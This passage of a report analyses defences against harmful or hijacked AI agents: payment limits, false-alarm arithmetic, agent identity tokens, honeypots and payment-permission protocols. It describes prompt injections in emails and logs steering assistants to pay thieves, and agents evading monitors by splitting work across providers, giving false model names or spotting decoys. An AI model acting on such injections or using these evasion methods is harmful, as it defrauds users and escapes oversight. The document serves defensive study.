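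The usual reply is that a narrow defender needs less trust than a general one. Bengio concedes something close to this when he says that existing systems are already safe, if not always fair or accurate, because they are neither general nor superhuman. But he wrote that before agents could break into companies. A defender with a narrow job may still run on the same general model as the agents it fights, because a model that could do nothing else would be too easy to outwit. The operator can, however, narrow the defender's permissions. If an agent that can only delay payments by an hour goes wrong or is hijacked, it can delay every payment by an hour. That would disrupt a bank, but the bank can know this limit in advance without understanding the agent's goals. The same limit means the agent can't stop a thief who waits an hour.

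### What works without a defensive agent?

Bengio, Clare and colleagues list many protections against AI-enabled harm that don't involve defensive agents, including two-step logins, regular checks for software flaws, networks divided to contain intruders, human control of critical functions, legal liability and insurance. They take these examples from efforts to manage older risks and warn that there is little evidence of how well any of them works against AI.

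We can compare such measures using a hypothetical customer who has $8,000 in her account and an assistant that can make payments. While she sleeps, a prompt injection hidden in an email makes the assistant send forty payments of $200 within a minute to people she has never paid.

| Measure | What happens to the $8,000 | What it costs honest customers | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer permissions: the assistant can pay only people on her list | It stays | She must add each new payee herself | The thief has her own login and doesn't need the assistant |
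| Safer software: the assistant ignores orders hidden in emails | It stays | Almost nothing | The next trick differs from the last |
| Slower transactions: first payments to a new payee wait a day | It stays, if she reads the alert | Urgent payments are late | She doesn't read the alert |
| Human confirmation: she approves new payees on her phone | It stays | A moment for each new payee | She approves from habit, or a caller talks her into it |
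| Liability: the assistant's provider must repay her | It goes, and she gets it back later | Possibly higher prices | The provider is bankrupt or out of reach |
| Defensive agent: the bank's agent spots the pattern and holds the rest | Perhaps $600 goes first | Nothing for most, a blocked payment for a few | It misses the pattern, or the attacker deceives it |

In this case, the defensive agent works less well than most of the simple measures. Hardly anyone needs to pay forty strangers at night, so forbidding it would inconvenience almost no one. Instructions hidden in an email also can't change a fixed limit, because the limit doesn't depend on what emails say. Liability does little to stop the payments as they happen, but it gives the provider a reason to build in the other limits beforehand.

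Payment controls such as delays and daily caps work better in some cases than in others. If a caller posing as the police persuades the customer to move her savings, she will add the payee, confirm the payment and perhaps wait out the delay. A defensive agent that can see other customers' payments could tell her that three of them paid the same stranger this week, which she wouldn't know. A wholesaler that pays hundreds of new suppliers a month can't wait a day before paying each one, and it needs the same permissions a thief would want. If a harmful agent steals from the customer while she sleeps, a daily cap of $500 would save most of her money, but the agent could take $500 a day for sixteen days if she never looked at her account.

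Fixed limits slightly inconvenience everyone, while a defensive agent causes more trouble for the few people it wrongly stops. The fifth premise is therefore false for many ordinary accounts, and a bank should set fixed limits on those first. The premise is most likely to be true where honest customers need to be able to do the same things as a thief, or where a thief has persuaded the customer to carry out the theft for him.

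## How can a defender recognise a harmful agent?

An agent that makes forty payments to strangers within a minute is easy to notice, but most harmful agents will be less obvious. A defender has to work out whether a visitor is an AI agent and, separately, whether it is doing harm. A website could once guess that an automated visitor was harmful, because few customers sent software to shop for them. That guess is becoming less reliable. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web*, an article on data from the security firm HUMAN Security, reports that AI-driven traffic tripled in a year. Honest agents also don't always identify themselves. In their May 2026 report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a study by Staufer and colleagues in which 6 of 30 ordinary web agents tried to pass as people using a normal browser.

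### Why agents are hard to spot

Much security software looks for signs of earlier attacks, such as a known malicious file or an address that attackers have used before. Agents weaken this method because they can write new code for each target. In 2025 Google documented a malicious program that prompted a language model to rewrite its entire source code every hour. Malware that changes its own appearance is not new, but making it used to require a specialist.

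Other software learns what is normal on a network and flags departures from it. This works well against human intruders, who fall into habits. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect harmful agents to vary their methods more, to keep each step too small to raise an alarm, and to use the same administrative tools as the agents that a firm's own IT department runs. So far this is mostly a forecast, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were noisy.

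An attacker can also divide the work among several models so that no single provider sees all of it. Anthropic could see the whole September 2025 campaign because the attackers ran it on Anthropic's agent. If they had split it among models from different providers, each provider would have seen only some of the requests, many of which would have looked innocent. Jones and colleagues, cited by Mittelsteadt and colleagues, tested this approach on malicious programming tasks and found that two models succeeded 43% of the time together, compared with 3% when used alone. Intruders who attacked the Mexican government combined models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

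Tracing an attack to the machine it came from may not help. *Proof Over Prediction*, the security vendor Zenity's account of its own decoy network, describes attackers taking over AI servers that firms have left exposed and using them, without the owners' knowledge, to run agents that attack others.

### Why most alarms are false

When harmful sessions are rare, even a very accurate detector can raise far more false alarms than true ones. In a hypothetical example, a platform handles one million agent sessions a day, 100 of which are harmful. Its detector catches 99% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It therefore raises 99 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so just under 1% of its alarms are correct.

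In general, if *b* is the base rate, *c* the share of harmful sessions caught and *f* the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are right is *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*). With a tiny *b*, almost everything depends on *f*. Catching all 100 harmful sessions instead of 99 would barely change the result, but flagging fewer harmless ones changes it a great deal:

| Harmless sessions flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
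|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 99 | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 99 | about 100 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 99 | about 10 | 91% |

If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, the detector in the top row needs about 210 people working eight-hour shifts every day. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, it would need four or five. The alternative is to let the defender act on every alarm, which in the top row means cutting off 9,999 innocent users to stop 99 harmful agents. The same calculation applies to banks' fraud models.

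A false-alarm rate as low as 0.01% is hard to demonstrate. A vendor that tests its detector on 1,000 harmless sessions and sees no false alarms has shown only that the true rate is probably below 0.3%. To support a claim of 0.01%, it would need about 30,000 harmless sessions without a false alarm, and those sessions would have to resemble the customer's traffic.

Real security teams already have too many alarms. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite Tariq and colleagues' finding that an average team receives 4,484 alarms a day and leaves 67% of them unreviewed. They also cite Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), who found that up to 99% of alarms are false in some workplaces. The detector in the example has a similarly high share of false alarms, even though it wrongly flags only one harmless session in a hundred.

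### Taking a second look

One remedy is to check the flagged sessions again. If the platform passes its 10,098 alarms to a second, equally accurate detector, 98 true alarms and 100 false ones remain, so about half are correct. This works only if the two detectors' errors are unrelated. If both use unusual hours as a warning sign, both will flag the same night worker's assistant.

AI alert sorting is meant to improve how security alerts are reviewed after they are raised. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that can remember earlier events, fetch more logs and check related users and machines before it decides whether an alert deserves attention. The defender gets a ranked list of alerts, with reasons for the ranking.

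Mittelsteadt and colleagues report two tests that give an idea of how much this helps. In a 2025 Cloud Security Alliance test, analysts with AI assistance finished investigations 45 to 61% faster than analysts working by hand, and were more accurate. Mohsin and colleagues ran a simulated exercise in which CyberAlly, an assistant trained on two years of incident records, worked beside human analysts. The average response time fell from eight hours to 90 minutes, and people had to review half as many alerts. The analysts checked everything at first and let the assistant handle routine decisions only once it had proved reliable.

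These results are better evidence about workload than about detection. An assistant that closes half of all alerts halves the workload even if one of those alerts was a real break-in, which would be a serious failure. Vendors also report large time savings, but Mittelsteadt and colleagues found few independent evaluations in working security teams.

Sorting alerts can fail in several ways. A system rewarded for reducing the number of alerts may dismiss too many. An attacker who knows that an AI model reads the logs can plant a prompt injection in them. The system's explanations for its decisions are also AI-generated, so a persuasive explanation may have little to do with why it closed an alert. In factories and power stations, the same alarm can mean an attack, a broken pump or normal variation, and few sites employ anyone who understands both the network and the machinery. Sorting also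 helps only if serious warnings reach someone who can respond, and at Hugging Face one never reached the people on call.

### What an agent identifier proves

An agent identifier gives the defender some information before the agent acts. In the scheme Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe, an agent presents a signed token that contains a permanent number and details such as who runs the agent, which model it uses and what it has permission to do. The receiving service checks the token against a registry, which also records whether the token has been revoked.

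In one fictional example, a hospital's agent submits insurance claims. The insurer confirms that the agent's token is genuine and gives it access. The agent then requests a patient's past insurance records, which its permissions don't cover. The insurer blocks the agent, warns other health organisations about its identifier and calls the hospital, where staff discover that a malicious prompt had hijacked it. Without the identifier, the insurer would not have known whose agent was making the requests or whom to call.

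The token was valid the whole time, but it showed only that the hospital was responsible for the agent, not what the agent would do. Similarly, a fraudster could register an agent through a company he has set up, and the registry would correctly confirm that this company runs it. The hijacked agent was detected because its requests did not match its permissions. There is no such mismatch when an agent does harm within its permissions, as when a bookkeeping assistant that is allowed to pay invoices pays a forged one.

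Existing schemes can verify less than the example assumes. They are better at confirming who issued or runs an agent than what it is permitted to do, and confirming what code and tools it is using is still largely a research problem. Some identify the organisation but not the particular agent. An agent that works through an ordinary browser has no simple way to present a token, and attackers may steal tokens or keep changing them. Developers are also building dozens of incompatible formats, so a service may receive a valid token that it can't read.

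What a defender should infer from a missing identifier depends on how many honest agents have one. Suppose that 90% of harmful agents have none, because attackers who run their own models have little reason to register. If 80% of honest agents have none either, a missing identifier hardly matters: it multiplies the odds of harm by about 1.1. If registration becomes routine and only 5% of honest agents lack an identifier, the odds rise 18-fold. Starting from the earlier base rate of 1 in 10,000, that still leaves a chance of only about 1 in 560 that the unregistered agent is harmful. (These figures are invented too.)

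A missing identifier is a good reason to record more of what an agent does or to limit how fast it can make requests, as Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest, but not to treat its owner as a criminal. A service may still refuse unregistered agents without believing that they are harmful, much as an office may require visitors to wear badges. Mittelsteadt and colleagues want operators of critical services to refuse them, starting with health and finance. This would turn away people including hobbyists and small firms that run open-weight models themselves, and the registry could become a tool of state control.

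### What honeypots have caught

A honeypot largely avoids the base-rate problem because ordinary users have little reason to touch a decoy, so even a crude alarm will usually be right. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect almost no false positives. They also suggest placing decoys outside the area a firm's own agents are allowed to access, to reveal any that an outsider has hijacked or that have strayed from their task. The operator should interpret these alarms more carefully, because an assistant that someone has carelessly told to summarise every file it can find will open the decoy too.

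Simple scanning programs probe exposed machines all the time, so a defender can't assume that a hostile visitor is an AI agent. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) describe a decoy server they built for the research organisation Palisade to distinguish AI agents from other visitors. They hid instructions in the text the server displays. Scanning programs can't understand the instructions and people are unlikely to obey them, but a language model might. They also timed the replies, because an agent answers faster than a person can type.

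In about three months the decoy recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts and 8 potential AI agents. *Hunting for AI Hackers*, the researchers' commentary on these early results, concludes that hacking agents exist but that their use for mass attacks has barely begun. By early 2026, according to Mittelsteadt and colleagues, the decoy had recorded more than 21 million attempts and 14 potential agents, or one in 1.5 million. Only three of the 14 had both obeyed the hidden instructions and answered at machine speed. The project's web page, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, at one point showed the same two agent counts at 16.6 million attempts, so the decoy seems to have caught no new agents in the several million attempts that followed.

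The low count could mean that few agents attack servers like this one, or that newer agents no longer follow the hidden instructions used to detect them. Developers train their models to ignore such instructions, which is good for users but makes this test weaker each year. The method also misses people who use AI for only part of an attack, and the decoy looked like a low-value target. The count is best read as a minimum for low-value servers like this one.

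Decoys that imitate AI systems attract many visitors. *OllamaDrama* (2026) describes four decoys made to look like exposed servers for running language models, two in a commercial cloud and two on a university network. In the 84 days to 20 September 2026, they logged 290,887 interactions from 2,793 internet addresses. Those totals cover all visitors, including simple scanners.

*Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to identify agents that doesn't depend on their obeying hidden instructions. Its decoys offer something an attacker wants, such as credentials, but only to a visitor that fills in forms. One form asks which model the agent runs on. Others ask for a written justification, as real company systems often do. The researchers ran simulated attacks with 15 models.

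The agents named their own model surprisingly often, though not always at once. In 32% of the runs, an agent gave at least one false name, often that of a retired model. Taking the first name that wasn't on a list of common false ones identified the right model in 89% of the runs. When no usable name appeared, the researchers compared the agent's writing with samples from known models. Using both methods, they picked the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time. In a separate test, they identified the harness (the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its commands) out of four in 92% of runs. When they told six of the models to give a fake name, the declared names became unreliable, but the writing still helped to identify the models.

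This is good evidence that agents leave traces even when they try to hide, although real attackers may use models or disguises that the researchers didn't test. Knowing which model an agent runs on can help a defender link two break-ins or warn the model's provider that someone is misusing it. But many people use the same popular models, including for honest agents, so the model alone doesn't identify the attacker or show that an agent is harmful.

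Agents can also learn to recognise decoys. Pasquini and colleagues cite a hacking agent that identified widely available honeypots in 97% of cases when its instructions listed the telltale signs, and in 19% without the list. Custom-built decoys should be harder to recognise, but they can cost far more. A decoy needn't be perfect to be useful. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a study by Ferguson-Walter and colleagues in which all 120 professional hackers exploring a network interacted with its decoys, including the hackers who knew it contained some.

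An attacker who recognises a honeypot can leave, or stay and feed it false information. In one case, attackers planted the web addresses of legitimate security companies in research honeypots, and other defenders then blocked those companies.

### Pooling what each defender sees

False information spreads among defenders because they share what they find. They have good reason to share, since an attack split among several models and victims may look harmless to any one defender. Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose a common standard for public warnings and a permanent exchange for sharing data that companies wouldn't publish.

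AI companies already publish warnings about misuse, but these are often late and vague. Some omit which version of a product the attackers used or how they got round its safeguards. Anthropic's report on the September 2025 campaign claimed that agents did 80 to 90% of the work but didn't explain how the company had measured this. A common standard would define such measures and set expectations for how soon companies publish warnings.

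It would also favour clues that are hard for an attacker to change. An agent can switch to a new internet address in seconds, but to steal a customer database it still has to find and copy the data. Lists of malicious files are also becoming less useful. The security company CrowdStrike found that 79% of the attacks detected in 2025 involved no malware. But the clues that are hardest to change are often the least specific. A nightly backup also finds and copies the customer database, so a warning about that behaviour could again cause a large number of false alarms. Attackers can also read public warnings, and companies may not adopt the standard.

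The proposed Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange would collect signals from AI developers and cloud companies, ideally as they arise, and look for attacks that no member could detect alone. It is modelled on the Global Signal Exchange, which Google launched in 2024 to combat scams. That exchange has grown from 40 million signals to over 700 million, and about 60% of the signals it shares are new to their recipients. This shows that competing companies will pool data about a common threat, but not how many of the signals are correct. Mittelsteadt and colleagues also point to an American programme in which electricity companies covering about 70% of the North American market automatically send network data to a central team.

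An exchange would still have little information about an agent that runs an open-weight model on its owner's machines. Its members might also have to share users' conversations, which raises problems under privacy law, and they would worry about competition law and revealing trade secrets. Attackers who broke into the exchange could learn what defenders can detect.

Pooling data can also make a mistake look better supported than it is. If one bank wrongly marks a small firm's assistant as hostile and ten others block it because of that report, the exchange may appear to hold eleven independent findings against the assistant. The exchange would need to record which members had seen the harm themselves.

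## How are payments screened when software agents do the buying?

Banks used automated systems to detect fraud long before AI agents could shop. Suppose a woman orders a $5,000 transfer to a roofer she has never paid before. Her bank checks the amount, the time, the payee's details, her past payments and the phone or computer she is using. A model trained on earlier payments uses these data to calculate a risk score, in the simplest case an estimate of the chance that the payment is fraudulent. The bank then compares the score with preset thresholds.

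If the risk score is low, the bank pays at once. If it is higher, the bank can ask the customer to confirm the payment in its app, hold the money while an employee investigates, or refuse the payment. If the bank suspects that a criminal is using the account, it can also freeze the whole account, which cuts the customer off from her wages and rent money.

When someone pays by card, the shop's payment processor sends the details through the card network to the bank that issued the card, which usually answers within seconds. The shop, the processor and the bank may each screen the payment, so a buyer who sees "declined" often can't tell which of them refused it. When someone buys through ChatGPT, OpenAI adds another layer of screening. OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*, which sets out how a buyer's card details reach the shop's processor, requires OpenAI to send a list of risk signals with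 them. Each signal has a type, a score and an action, such as "blocked", "manual review" or "authorized".

### Where to set the threshold

Let *p* be the chance that a payment is fraudulent, *H* the loss if the bank lets a fraud through, and *C* the cost of blocking an honest payment. Letting the payment through costs *pH* on average, and blocking it costs (1 − *p*)*C*. Blocking is therefore cheaper when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to:

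*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

Suppose wrongly blocking the roofer's $5,000 payment costs $50 in wasted time and a late start on the roof. The threshold is then 50/5,050, or about 1%. About 99 in 100 payments at that threshold are honest, but blocking them still makes sense because one missed fraud costs as much as 100 wrongful blocks. For a $20 purchase with the same $50 cost, the threshold would be 71%.

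The result changes if the bank considers only its own costs. Most of the $50 falls on the customer and the roofer, while the bank may lose only $1 on a support call. If the bank has to refund frauds in full, its threshold for blocking a transfer falls to 1/5,001, or about 0.02%. Suppose that 30,000 transfers a month score between 0.02% and 1%, and 30 of them are fraudulent. Blocking them all saves the bank $150,000 in refunds and adds about $30,000 in support calls. The bank comes out about $120,000 ahead, while the 29,970 honest customers and their payees lose almost $1.5 million.

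An extra check can avoid many of these blocks. If a check costs *k* per payment and stops a share *s* of frauds, it is better than approving when *p* is above *k*/(*sH*), and better than blocking when *p* is below (*C* − *k*)/(*C* + (1 − *s*)*H*). If a confirmation in the app costs $1 of the customer's time and stops 80% of frauds, a bank that counts everyone's costs should approve transfers with a fraud risk below 0.025%, ask for confirmation between 0.025% and about 4.7%, and block transfers above that. All these figures are invented. The calculation also works only if the score is a true probability, and a model may rank payments correctly but still score a 1% risk as 5%.

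### What central banks found in a simulation

*Project Hertha* tested how well models can spot accounts used for money laundering, including accounts that receive the proceeds of fraud. The BIS Innovation Hub, the technology arm of the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, ran the experiment with the Bank of England. No suitable set of real payments with known criminals existed, so the project simulated 1.8 million accounts and 308 million transactions over a year, modelled on the United Kingdom. About 1% of accounts and 0.04% of transactions were illicit. The simulated criminals used ten kinds of laundering scheme, and the project left three of them out of the training data to test how well the models detected unfamiliar schemes.

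The experiment compared banks with the operator of the payment system. Banks know a lot about their own customers, while the operator sees transfers between all banks but knows only each transfer's time, amount, purpose, and coded sender and receiver. Each model flagged the riskiest 1% of accounts.

| Who does the screening | Illicit accounts found, known schemes | New schemes | All schemes |
|---|---|---|---|
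| Banks alone | 52% | 33% | 44% |
| Payment system alone | 48% | 31% | 39% |
| Banks using the payment system's scores | 57% | 41% | 49% |

Sharing scores helped most with new schemes, but the banks still missed more than half of the accounts involved. The table also implies many false alarms. About 1% of accounts were illicit and the models flagged 1%, so when banks found 44% of the illicit accounts, about 56% of the accounts they flagged were innocent. At a bank with a million customers, that would be about 5,600 innocent people.

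Flagging fewer accounts reduces false alarms but also catches fewer illicit accounts. When the payment system flagged only its 500 riskiest accounts, 5% of them were innocent. When it flagged enough accounts to find 51% of the illicit ones, 73% of those flagged were innocent. BIS Innovation Hub calls these percentages false-positive rates, but they are shares of the flagged accounts. The false-positive rate in the earlier base-rate calculation was a share of all harmless cases, which gives a much lower figure. For comparison, the project cites reports that up to 95% of the alerts in many real bank systems are false.

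The models needed past examples to learn from. Those that only looked for unusual activity found just 6% of the illicit accounts, and 92 to 95% of their flags were wrong, because they treated any rare pattern as suspicious. The experiment did not include AI agents or business accounts. Experts designed its criminals, who did not change their methods when caught.

Europol, the EU's police agency, estimates that countries intercept and recover less than 2% of illicit money flows, so a bank's list of confirmed cases covers only a small part of the crime the bank is trying to detect.

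Wrongful refusals are also hard to count. Victims usually complain when a bank approves a fraud, but a customer whose honest payment is refused may just use another card, and the bank may record the refusal as a fraud prevented. To measure how often its refusals are wrong, a bank could approve a small random sample of the payments it would normally refuse and accept the losses. Otherwise, it relies partly on its own assumption that the payments it refused were fraudulent.

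The BIS Innovation Hub proposes a system in which banks report what happened to each flagged account, including whether they closed it, and the model learns from the reports. If a bank closes an innocent customer's account, the model may learn to treat similar customers as criminals. The Hub also notes that banks must avoid tipping off people under investigation, so a customer whose account is frozen may get no explanation, and without one she can't know what evidence would clear her.

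### What changes when an agent pays

Much of payment screening exists to catch one person pretending to be another. *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*, by the payment processor Worldpay, explains that this screening uses details of the buyer's device, typing speed and mouse movements. If a customer's AI assistant orders roofing materials from six suppliers at three in the morning, from a data centre in another country, the device and location are those of the company hosting the assistant, and the typing speed doesn't help identify the customer.

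The law firm Freshfields (2026) points out that legitimate agents can produce suspicious-looking payment patterns within seconds. A bank that keeps its old fraud model will refuse many legitimate payments. If it retrains the model to ignore these signals, fraudsters' agents will get through more easily. Freshfields suggests giving the model new data, such as the user's original instruction, the agent's identity token and its past transactions. The bank would then check whether the customer permitted the payment, since she no longer makes it herself.

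Extra checks also become less useful. European and UK rules on "strong customer authentication" generally require two separate proofs that the customer is present, such as a password and a code sent to their phone. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, considers these rules a poor fit for agents that make several payments on someone's behalf. If the agent can read the bank's messages and enter the code itself, *s* in the formula falls towards zero, and the check only adds delay.

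Card companies began by identifying the agents. Visa announced its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025, and Mastercard has a similar scheme called Agent Pay. Both build on a method from the internet company Cloudflare, which Lohe and Allen describe in *Securing agentic commerce*. An agent's developer registers it with the card company, which publishes a key that anyone can use to check the agent's signature. The agent signs each request to a shop and marks whether it is browsing or paying. Cloudflare, acting for the shop, checks that the signature is genuine and hasn't expired, and that the request hasn't been used before. Shops used to rely on an agent's internet address and its own description of its software, both of which an attacker can fake.

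Lohe and Allen also describe a planned setting that would let every agent registered with Visa or Mastercard past a shop's other bot defences. The shop would refuse many fewer honest agents, but it would also admit a registered agent that someone had hijacked, like the hospital's agent in the earlier example. To catch a hijacked agent, the shop or the bank needs to know what the agent's user allowed it to buy.

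### How the schemes record permission

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a specification associated with Google, records permission in signed documents called mandates. The process depends on whether the user is there to approve the purchase. If she is, she sees the final basket and signs for it. If she isn't, she signs a set of limits in advance. Mastercard gives the example of an order for a tennis racket and some balls, under $300, from one named shop. Under AP2, such a purchase would work like this:

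1. The assistant drafts the limits, and a trusted screen shows them to the user. After she approves them, they go into signed "open" mandates that also name the assistant's key.
2. The assistant fills a basket, and the shop signs the contents and price.
3. The assistant signs two "closed" mandates for this exact basket. One goes to the shop, and the other to the company that supplies the card details. A cryptographic fingerprint of the basket ties them together, so any later change to the basket is visible.
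4. The shop and the card-details company each check the closed mandates against the limits, and refuse if anything is outside them.

AP2 treats the assistant as a possible attacker. No language model may run the trusted screen, and all the checks must use ordinary code that gives the same answer every time. If a web page contains hidden instructions to spend $900, the assistant may obey them, but the payment will still fail because it breaks a fixed limit, the kind that worked well for the customer with $8,000 in her account. The weak point is the first step, where the assistant drafts the limits. If it has misunderstood the user or already been hijacked, the user may approve bad limits out of habit.

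*Verifiable Intent*, a related design that Mastercard published with Google in March 2026, uses three layers of signatures. The card provider vouches for the user for about a year, the user authorises the agent for between 24 hours and 30 days, and the agent signs each purchase with a signature that lasts about five minutes. Software can enforce limits on the amount, the payee and the shop, but the product's name, brand, colour and size are only informational. The scheme would therefore stop a $350 racket that exceeds the user's limit, or a racket from the wrong shop, but it might let through a $290 child's racket that the user can't play with.

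OpenAI's scheme is simpler. The payment token works once, for one shop and one checkout, up to a maximum amount and until a set time, so a stolen token is nearly worthless. But the specification has no field for a signed record of what the user asked for, so the token is weaker evidence if the user later says the assistant bought the wrong thing.

Budgets that cover several purchases are harder to enforce. Suppose someone allows an agent to spend $300 a month on groceries. Three shops could each approve a $150 basket because each is under the limit, but the total would be $450. AP2 forbids an agent to reuse one set of limits unless the earlier purchase was rejected, but a hijacked agent might do so anyway, so someone else has to track the total. In September 2026 EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for card payments, published a draft framework for a shared record that shops and banks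 could consult before, during and after a purchase (EMVCo, 2026). The record could show what the consumer allowed the agent to do and whether that permission was still active, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments*. Later EMVCo publications may add standard ways to identify agents.

These documents are early design drafts and contain no evidence on how much fraud the schemes prevent. A valid mandate makes it much less likely that someone stole the card, but it is little evidence that the shop is real, since a user can sign sensible limits for a purchase from a fake roofing supplier. Banks will therefore still need to screen the payee, and they can use their existing methods because the agent has changed only the buyer's side of the payment.

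### Who pays when the screening fails?

In the United States, federal law limits consumers' losses from unauthorised payments if they report the payments properly. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) puts the usual limits at $50 for credit cards and up to $500 for debit cards and other electronic transfers. The bank bears the rest. Who bears the loss from an agent's payment therefore depends on whether the payment counts as authorised.

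Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) argues that under Regulation E, which covers debit cards and transfers, a consumer who gives an agent her credentials is usually presumed to have authorised its payments, even those she didn't intend. There are exceptions if she had told the bank that the agent no longer had permission or if the bank broke its own security procedures. The law firm considers the question largely settled between customer and bank, and sees more risk in disputes between users and the companies that provide the agents. CBA, a trade association of mostly large American banks, also warns that consumers may have to pay for their agents' mistakes.

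*New Reg E Liability* (Lande, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion and warns that shopping agents could dramatically increase what banks owe under the same regulation. The wording allows both views, because CBA describes the exception as applying when a consumer gives a card or credentials to "another person", and software is not obviously a person. Hijacking makes the question even harder, because the user gave her credentials to an assistant that a thief then directed.

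Credit cards give the buyer somewhat more protection. Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a reprint of the Goodwin article, says a card payment counts as authorised if whoever made it had "actual, implied, or apparent authority", which arguably covers an agent that exceeded its instructions. But the buyer can also dispute a charge for goods that she didn't accept or that didn't arrive as agreed. She would have a better chance of getting her money back for the child's racket if her assistant had used a credit card.

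The United Kingdom has not decided how to treat these payments. In March 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates payment firms, said it would consider whether agent payments need new rules, as Payment Expert (2026) reported. The government's July consultation covers whether the rules on authentication, consent and liability should change, according to Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?*. Malcolm Dowden of Pinsent Masons thinks the main difficulty is determining when an agent has exceeded its user's authority.

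Freshfields suggests that regulators might borrow from the UK's rules on scams in which a criminal tricks someone into sending a bank transfer. Since October 2024, banks have had to refund most victims of these scams up to a limit, with the sending and receiving banks sharing the cost. The comparison is imperfect because a scam victim chose to make the payment, while the user of a hijacked agent may not have known about it.

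The new schemes provide evidence for such disputes but don't settle them. Neither AP2 nor Verifiable Intent covers dispute resolution, and OpenAI leaves refunds and disputed charges to the shop and its payment processor.

The law gives customers less when a bank wrongly blocks a payment. The US Electronic Fund Transfer Act makes banks liable for damage they cause by failing to make a properly ordered transfer, but only within the account's terms, which often let the bank hold suspicious payments. UK banks may delay a suspicious transfer for up to four business days, and must then cover any interest and charges the delay causes. If the roofer gives the woman's slot to another customer and rain comes through her ceiling, her loss is much larger than a late fee.

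Liability rules therefore change whom the bank blocks. If customers must pay for whatever their agents do, the bank's *H* is close to zero, and it has little financial reason to stop a hijacked assistant. If the bank must refund every bad payment by an agent and owes almost nothing for a wrongful block, its threshold is near 0.02%, and refusing all agents may be its cheapest option. A bank that bore both the $5,000 fraud loss and the $50 cost of a wrongful block would choose the 1% threshold out of self-interest.

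## How can a harmful agent be stopped, and how far may a defender go?

What a defender may do about an agent it suspects is harmful depends mostly on who owns the machines involved. A defender can stop almost anything on its own systems. On a provider's systems it has to ask the provider, and on anyone else's it needs the owner's consent or a government's authority.

An AI agent needs a model to choose its next step, a machine to run on, and credentials, such as passwords and keys, to act on other systems. Removing any one of these stops the agent, but often only in some of the places where it operates.

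| What the defender removes | Who can remove it | What may carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | The organisation that issued them | Sessions that are already open, and credentials the agent stole or created |
| The machine | Its owner, or the cloud company that rents it out | Copies of the agent on other machines |
| The model | The company that hosts it | An agent that can switch to another company's model or an open-weight one |

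### On the operator's own systems

Suppose a logistics firm finds that its purchasing agent is ordering goods for an address nobody recognises. The firm can revoke the agent's password, but that may not stop the agent at once. Many systems issue a temporary pass at login, and other services accept it until it expires. If the pass lasts an hour, the agent can keep ordering for up to that long. The firm therefore also has to end open sessions and look for other credentials the agent may have collected.

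The firm can also isolate the machine by blocking its network connections. It is usually better to leave the machine running, because switching it off erases its working memory, which may hold the agent's instructions and the keys it was using. The order of these steps matters, because an intruder who is still on the machine may read any new passwords the firm issues.

Pausing an agent is gentler, because it stops the agent between steps and keeps its unfinished work. IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent* describes a product from the company JetStream that records what each of a firm's agents is supposed to do. If an agent does something else, such as a flight scheduler trying to order computers, the product can isolate and restart it without stopping the others. Jared Phipps, JetStream's co-founder, compares stopping them all to closing an assembly plant because one machine failed.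 He also says that most rogue agents are just stuck in a loop that wastes money. Phipps has a commercial interest in restarts, and they suit a stuck agent better than a hijacked one, because a restarted agent will read the prompt injection again if it is still in the agent's mailbox.

Stopping an agent also doesn't reveal what it has already done. IT Brew cites a survey by the monitoring company WanAware in which about 90% of IT managers were confident they could find and remove rogue agents, but only 26% believed they could work out within minutes how much those agents had affected.

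Acting at once can also backfire, because an intruder that loses one password knows that someone has noticed it. Security teams sometimes watch an intruder until they have found all its footholds, then cut them off together. Waiting is riskier against agents that spread as fast as those at Hugging Face did.

### Which actions should wait for a person?

Suppose a hospital's defender estimates a 20% chance that someone has hijacked the agent that schedules operations. A hijacked agent would do $2,000 of damage a minute, and a member of staff needs 15 minutes to investigate. Letting the agent run until she finishes would cost $6,000 on average (0.2 × 15 × $2,000). Pausing it until then would cost $1,000 if it has not been hijacked, or $800 on average (0.8 × $1,000), so the defender should pause it immediately.

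If wiping the agent's machine costs $100,000 when the agent is innocent, the average cost of a mistake is $80,000, far more than the cost of waiting. Once the defending software has paused the agent, which is reversible, there is much less reason to hurry, so a person can decide about the irreversible wipe with better evidence.

This only works if stopping is safe. An agent that controls a building's ventilation can't just stop, so its operator needs a simpler controller or a trained person to take over. Pausing can also leave a task in a dangerous state, for instance if the agent has deleted a patient's old booking but not yet made the new one.

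Dividing the work among several defenders makes such limits easier to set. Lazer and colleagues describe a proposal by Oesch and colleagues to give each defensive agent one narrow stage, such as detection or recovery. The hospital could then let its containment agent pause other agents but not delete anything. The agent that reads suspicious emails would not be allowed to pause anything, because reading them makes it the most exposed to prompt injection.

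### Asking a provider to act

When victims can't reach a harmful agent, a company whose services it uses can often stop it. The company that hosts the agent's model can suspend the attacker's account, which stops every agent that relies on that account. Anthropic did this in the September 2025 campaign, closing the attackers' accounts as it identified them during an investigation of about ten days. A cloud company can disconnect the rented machine an agent runs on, and a bank can freeze the account that pays for the machine.

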